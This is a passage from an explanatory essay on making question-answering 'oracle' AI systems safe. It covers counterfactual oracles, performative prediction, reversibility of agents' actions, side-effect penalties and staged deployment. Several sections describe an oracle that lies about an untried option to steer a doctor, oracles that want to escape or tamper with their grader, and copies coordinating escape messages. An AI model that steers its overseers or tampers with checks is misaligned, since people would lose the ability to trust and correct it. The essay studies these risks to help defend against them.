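To apply the definition, the operator has to know roughly how people will react to each answer. That is easy for predictions about asteroids but difficult for predictions about financial markets. Showing the answer to fewer people reduces its effect on the outcome, although one reader with enough money could still move a small company's share price.

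### Erasing the answer only in a model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which people receive every answer. The system learns a model of the real world, then makes a copy, called the planning world, whose only difference is that the people in it always see a blank screen. The system finds the answer that would best describe the planning world's future and displays it in the real world. As in the original design, the oracle gains nothing from the effect of its answer on real readers.

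Real people never see a blank screen, so the system has no direct evidence of what would happen if they did. In the company example, the system could learn from a long record of published forecasts that profit equals 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. It might then treat silence as a forecast of zero and predict a profit of 4.2, when the correct figure is 6. More published forecasts would not correct the mistake.

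Holtman notes that occasionally erasing real answers would supply the missing evidence, but this brings back some of the original drawback. A less wasteful source is the record of times when people received answers to unrelated questions. Those answers revealed as little about the company as a blank screen would have, so the profits that followed are a reasonable guide to the company's value when nobody reads the prediction. Holtman's version still has a problem if people in the planning world routinely consult a second oracle when their screen is blank.

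### Forecasts that take their readers into account

Economists argued about self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one forecast remains correct after publication if people's reactions change smoothly as the forecast changes.

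Machine-learning researchers have studied the subject since 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. For the company, that means finding 10.5, the answer the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid. The better approach depends on whether the operator cares more about accuracy or about keeping the oracle from choosing the outcome.

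Accurate forecasts can be of very little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasts can match the resulting probabilities perfectly while explaining none of the variation between cases. For example, if an oracle tells every student they have a 50% chance of passing an exam, the strong students might relax and the weak ones work harder until each has a 50% chance. The forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated, but a teacher couldn't use them to find out who needs help.

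One remedy is to ask what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or less, the government does nothing and there are many. Every single-number forecast is therefore wrong. (Simon's theorem does not apply, because the government's reaction jumps at 50%.) But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct, and stays correct after the government reads it.

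However, conditional forecasts give the oracle a new way to manipulate, because it can lie about the option that nobody chooses. Hudson repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to medicine. One treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%. The oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment, and the oracle's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If it claims that the first treatment cures only 20%, the doctor picks the second and never discovers the lie. The oracle's honest forecast for the second treatment then has a higher expected score, 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

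Othman and Sandholm proved that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such steering if the doctor always picks the option that looks best. Hudson gets around this result by using two forecasters and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. Neither gains by steering the doctor to a more predictable treatment, because that raises both forecasters' accuracy equally. If one understates the first treatment's chance of success, the other can report the true 50%. A doctor who goes by the more hopeful forecast for each treatment then picks the first, and the forecaster that understated it can expect a lower score than its rival.

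In small experiments, training on this score improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. Hudson's main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities and optimize only their scores, so two oracles that both had escape as a goal could still cooperate.

Researchers at LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI described earlier, separate predicting the effects of possible answers from choosing which answer to give. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training questions of the form "what would be the probability of this event if you were to answer q?", for many values of q. The predictor only estimates the consequences of each answer. Bengio and colleagues then have ordinary software select an answer that would remain correct once published, using written rules that people can audit, such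 as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no answer would remain correct, the software picks one that comes close. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that the predictor evaluates these hypothetical questions accurately.

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. This is the smallest set that contains exactly the results people could bring about by acting on any part of it, including the result if they heard nothing. If the answer has to be an interval and people react steadily, it runs from the value that would occur if nobody read the forecast to the self-confirming value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the company, the interval is 6 to 10.5.

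In the startup example, such an answer can cover a wide range. In Heitzig's version, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing, and repeated forecasting from there leads down to 10%. The smallest set contains values from 10% to 40% and leaves out the two optimistic forecasts, although either would be accurate if announced. A variant that treats all the self-confirming forecasts equally gives 10% to 90%, which would hardly help the founder. The method also needs good estimates of how people would react to answers they have never been given.

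### Whether the oracle cares only about one episode

All of these designs assume that training gives the system the goal that its designers reward. For the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles, that goal must be only the reward for the current episode.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that gives the same dangerous answer, K, to every question. Even with frequent erasures, somebody would eventually read K and release it. Armstrong replied that the oracle's reward is episodic, so it has no incentive to influence later events, and that its designers can define the reward this way. The commenter thought this amounted to assuming that the AI would "play nice".

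This method assumes that the oracle cares only about its score. At an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle that gives a manipulative answer instead of an accurate one loses its score only one time in a hundred. That is enough to deter an oracle with no other goal, but one that also cared about escaping would give up very little.

Some training methods favour long-term planning even when each reward covers only one episode. A participant in the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles* described a method that leaves a model unchanged after a success and scrambles it after a failure. After many rounds, the remaining model is likely to be one whose behaviour makes its later episodes succeed too. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current example and has no obvious bias of this kind. But another participant, Evan, thought it might still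 produce a model that plans ahead, if such models are simpler or easier to find through training.

Hudson lists further ways that steering could arise in language models and other predictors. A model might learn to search for the answer with the best expected score. Companies might keep the models whose forecasts come true most often, which favours steering even if no single training step does. A model trained only on the past, which it could not influence, might behave differently once its inputs indicate that people are reading its forecasts.

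Testing may not distinguish an oracle that wants its answer to be close to the truth from one that wants the grading computer to record a high score, because the two behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper with the computer. Another commenter on *Oracle paper* pointed out that an oracle might also reason about its copies. If identical oracles make identical choices, its decision to send an escape message is evidence that earlier copies sent one too, and that one of them may already have escaped and could rescue it before the episode ends.

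Bengio and colleagues try to bound the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they perform in training. If r is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and training multiplies that share by at most c, then the risk is at most c × r. For example, if r is one in a billion and c is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect r to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and c to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for its effect on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a figure for a real system. They also concede that a hidden goal-seeking process could survive inside the network in a form that is never expressed in words.

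## Acting on an answer: reversibility and side effects

Most answers do nothing until somebody acts on them, although a published forecast can change events just by being read. The effect then depends on who acts, with what equipment and in what conditions. Suppose an oracle may answer only with a number from 1 to 8. A wrong number is harmless if it sets the colour of the lobby lights in an office building, but it may release toxic gas if it selects which valve to open in a chemical plant. The answer type, bit budget and release gate can be identical in both cases.

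Restricting the form of an answer rules out some uses, since a number from 1 to 8 cannot contain the design of a weapon. But the restriction cannot by itself make the use of the answer reversible or free of side effects, because those depend on the action people take.

### True answers that do harm

Checking that an answer is correct doesn't show what side effects acting on it will have or whether they can be reversed. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime is about 1,024 bits long. If an oracle supplies one of them, the checker only has to confirm that it lies strictly between 1 and N and divides N exactly, which takes one division.

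The earlier example, 8,633 = 89 × 97, can serve as a toy key. Its owner publishes N = 8,633 and a second number, e = 5, and keeps secret a third number, d, for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 88 × 96 = 8,448. Anyone who learns the factor 89 can divide to get 97, calculate 8,448 and find d = 5,069, since 5 × 5,069 = 3 × 8,448 + 1. They can then read messages encrypted with the key and sign documents in the owner's name.

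If a question asks for the smaller prime factor of an RSA modulus, only one value is correct, so the answer satisfies every restriction described so far. The correct answer is harmful because it lets anyone who has it work out the private key, and nobody can withdraw it from people who have copied it. The owner can protect later messages by switching to a new key, but an eavesdropper who has the factor can still read recorded messages that were encrypted directly with the old key.

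The operator could reduce the harm by having the gate withhold the factor and release only the word "factored", so that the owner knows to replace the key. But to choose that answer type, the operator has to realise beforehand what people could do with the factor.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do with discoveries of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies explain in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed" (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to move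 their own systems to newer standards, which rely on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Anthropic had published similar work in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The attacks could be published because neither affected any system in use.

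According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. If the scheme is in use, however, running that check on somebody's key carries out the attack, so making such an answer easy to verify also makes the harm easier.

Withholding an answer mainly gives defenders time. The joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Even a warning without details can have side effects. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets, although neither company had released its methods.

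### Permitting only actions that people can undo

An operator could permit only answers that correspond to actions people already know how to undo. Then it may not matter which answer the oracle picks.

Suppose a town's water utility has eight pumping schedules, all of which its engineers have used before, and asks an oracle which one would save the most electricity next month. The answer carries 3 bits. If the choice turns out badly, the engineers can return to the old schedule within minutes, as they have practised. This is a good use of a restricted oracle. The engineers' experience with the eight schedules provides the protection, and the answer type limits the oracle to those schedules.

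The difficulty is knowing whether an action is reversible. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions in advance, cites the definition from classical planning: an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three stricter conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever acts must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They sort actions into five classes:

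| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
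| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as after disclosure | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools that AI agents use. They put 333 in R0. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. When Sufi reviewed a sample of these draft labels with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning less reversible. The review was not independent, but it suggests that an operator who drafts such a list should expect some actions to be harder to undo than they look.

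Their experiments also show why an undo command is not enough. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit along with the agent's. A method that compared the current version with the versions before and after the agent's edit kept the colleague's work. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed.

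Combinations can be dangerous here too, as they were with the two flood-control pumps. Switching suddenly from one safe schedule to another can cause a pressure surge that bursts an old pipe. The engineers therefore have to test the 8 × 7 = 56 possible changes between schedules, including returns to the old schedule, as well as the schedules themselves.

Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in recorded attacks on AI agents. An agent can leak a private file by reading it and then opening a web page with the file's text in the address, even though each step looks harmless by itself. In 29 attacks, a rule that required approval before actions that write data covered 18 of the harmful actions. A rule that was also based on what the agent had already read covered all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. It covered the other 11 only because it treated a web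 visit as a possible disclosure.

Delayed effects can outlast the action that caused them. If a new schedule keeps water in the tanks longer, the chlorine in the water slowly declines, and people may fall ill weeks later. The engineers can still restore the old schedule in minutes, but people who are already ill will not recover as a result.

People also cannot unlearn an answer they have read. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always remove what an AI agent has read by cutting it from the agent's context, but can only partly undo the agent's changes to the world. A machine that the operator resets afterwards is therefore a safer recipient for a sensitive answer than a person, although acting on the answer may still reveal it to others.

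Reading can also close off later choices. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies tasks in which reading something can prevent an AI agent from making a change it needs to make, with no way to undo this during the episode. A human example is an official who opens a rival's sealed bid and can no longer take part in the tender.

Operators cannot assume that existing software will let them undo an action. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design for safer agents that saves the current state before any destructive action, but acknowledges that this may not help with sent emails or published messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and state and found that only 27 had any way to roll back a mistake. Methods for undoing effects outside the system, such as payments, were even rarer.

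### Two measures of side effects

A list of reversible actions depends on people anticipating what could go wrong. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, have looked for a general measure of side effects that would make such a list unnecessary. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changes the world more than it needs to. They calculate the penalty by comparing the actual state with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing.

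Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the options that an action removes. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max E(γᴺ)

Here N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. With γ = 1 and no element of chance, R is 1 if the agent can reach y and 0 if it cannot. If S is the set of all states, s the actual state and s′ the baseline, the relative reachability penalty is

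d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum is over every state y in S.

For example, a robot might start on square 1 of a four-square corridor, with a crate on square 2. The robot can push the crate but cannot pull it or get past it. The six possible arrangements, written as (robot, crate), are (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3), (1, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 4), and the robot can reach all of them from the start. After one push the arrangement is (2, 3), and the robot can never return to (1, 2), so with γ = 1 the penalty is 1/6. A second push also rules out (1, 3) and (2, 3), so its penalty, compared with stopping after the first push, is 2/6. A cruder measure based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline would give both pushes the maximum penalty of 1.

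*Conservative Agency* by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduces attainable utility preservation, which considers goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

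SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the agent's main task and λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose one auxiliary goal in the corridor gives 1 point for each step that ends with the crate on square 2, and another does the same for square 4. Points lose 10% of their value with each step. If the robot does nothing on its first step, it can still earn up to 10 points for the first goal and 8.1 for the second. If it pushes, these maximums become 0 and 9. The penalty is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, and the scale is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses 0.67 × 10.9/18.1, or about 0.40. It would still push for an immediate reward of 1, but not for one of 0.3.

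The 0.9 comes from a goal that pushing made easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues penalize such gains because an agent that avoids being switched off also becomes better able to pursue most goals.

### What the experiments found

The agents' behavior in Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds depended heavily on the baseline. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, agents using either measure took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another, agents earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the penalty compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted and the vase had broken, many versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided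 both problems.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used this baseline in five grid worlds. Their full method passed all five tests, including one in which the agent had to leave its off switch alone. Relative reachability, tested with the baseline in which the agent never acted, failed the off-switch test and the vase test. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. In one world, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

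The results were more mixed in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states and patterns that change by themselves. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty there with just one auxiliary goal. On the task with the most random change, the penalized agent caused 39% as many side effects as an agent without the penalty and earned 11% more reward. It caused about three quarters as many on another task, and on a third it caused 63% as many but earned less reward. The penalty did not prevent harmful mistakes while the agent was still learning.

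*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes remaining problems with impact regularizers. Doing nothing is not a safe baseline for an AI driving a car. The size of a change is also a poor measure of its harm. If an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste, it might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

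More recent work uses other systems to judge an action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the values Qᵢ with scores from several weaker AI models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposed action and for a cautious alternative. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful choice and falls after a harmless one, until harm occurs at about the rate the operator has chosen.

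Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software repairs. An AI agent wrote three versions of each repair, and the most thorough version had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability. Always choosing the most thorough version solved 29.0% of the tasks but let through a vulnerability 55.0% of the time. With the target for vulnerabilities set at 5%, the method let one through 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 12.0% solved by always choosing the most cautious version. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes because it learns from harm that has already happened. An oracle's operator could not rely on it if the first bad answer could be catastrophic.

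The original measures can't simply be added to the release gate as further tests. Both compare the results of acting with the results of doing nothing, which requires a model of the world or a great deal of experience in it. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for calculating the results of inaction, and the planning agents in *Conservative Agency* also had perfect models. The SafeLife agent learned its auxiliary values from a million steps of play. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes a way to protect people's ability to pursue their goals, also assumes a suitable world model and leaves training that model to other work.

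An answer checker has only a question, an answer and a specification, so it can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 but not whether anyone uses 8,633 as a key. The operator could add a simulator of the relevant part of the world, but the check would be only as accurate as the simulator. If the oracle supplied the simulator, it could leave out the effects that mattered.

### Testing an answer in use

People therefore have to manage the consequences outside the gate. The following procedure suits answers whose use they can delay and divide into parts:

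| Step | At the water utility | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended change | Use less electricity, with the same pressure and water quality | Something changes that the statement did not mention |
| Set the rollback test | Restore the old schedule if pressure or chlorine falls below a stated level | Staff adjust the level after seeing the readings |
| Record the answer | Log the question, answer, intended change and rollback test | The first change to the pumps came before the log entry |
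| Rehearse in an isolated copy | Simulate the new schedule and the return to the old one | The simulator cannot reproduce last month's readings |
| Separate the roles | An engineer who did not ask the question decides whether to use the answer | The engineer approves everything, or approves before the rehearsal ends |
| Apply in stages | Change one district, then three, then the whole town | Each stage starts before the results of the last are in |

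The statement should include what must stay the same, because a plan can do harm by leaving something out, as in Gwern's example of the unchanged database password. Nobody can list everything, so any unexpected change is a reason to pause even if it looks harmless.

A rollback test needs a measurement, a threshold, a deadline and a named person with authority to act on the result. The engineers should also check that restoring the old schedule would not undo later work, for example by reopening a valve that a repair crew has closed. If they have never completed a rollback in rehearsal, they should treat the new schedule as irreversible.

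The record makes it harder to rewrite the prediction or the threshold afterwards. For a small utility, an ordinary log is enough if it is kept on a machine where the engineer who acts on the answer cannot edit it. Regulated decisions may justify a ledger like the one Avni and colleagues propose.

Separating the roles protects against a questioner who has come to trust the oracle or wants its answer to be right. The engineer should see the schedule number, the intended change and the rehearsal results, but no other text from the oracle. Too many approval requests can defeat this safeguard. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs, the rule that caught all 29 attacks would also have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. The utility can limit these requests by letting staff make changes in the first two classes without the engineer's approval.

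A first stage can easily be too small to reveal a problem. If a schedule causes trouble in one home in a thousand, a trial in 100 randomly chosen homes has less than a 10% chance of including any of them, and it takes 3,000 homes to raise that chance to 95%. A single district is less informative than a random sample, since the trouble may occur only at the far end of the network. Each stage also has to last longer than the slowest effect the engineers want to detect takes to appear, which for chlorine might be weeks.

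A hostile oracle could choose a schedule that fails only when the whole town uses it, for example because all the districts then refill their tanks at the same hour. A staged rollout would not reveal this, and the rehearsal would reveal it only if the simulator covered the whole network. The rollback test must therefore still apply after the last stage.

Disclosure needs a different kind of staging, because an answer can't be recalled once it has spread. The operator can still control who learns it first. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government before the public and withheld their methods while others prepared to change their systems. An oracle's operator who receives the factor of a key in use could likewise warn only the key's owner, and keep the factor inside the gate at least until the owner has replaced the key. Even then, the operator may have to keep the factor secret for as long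 as old messages encrypted with that key remain sensitive.
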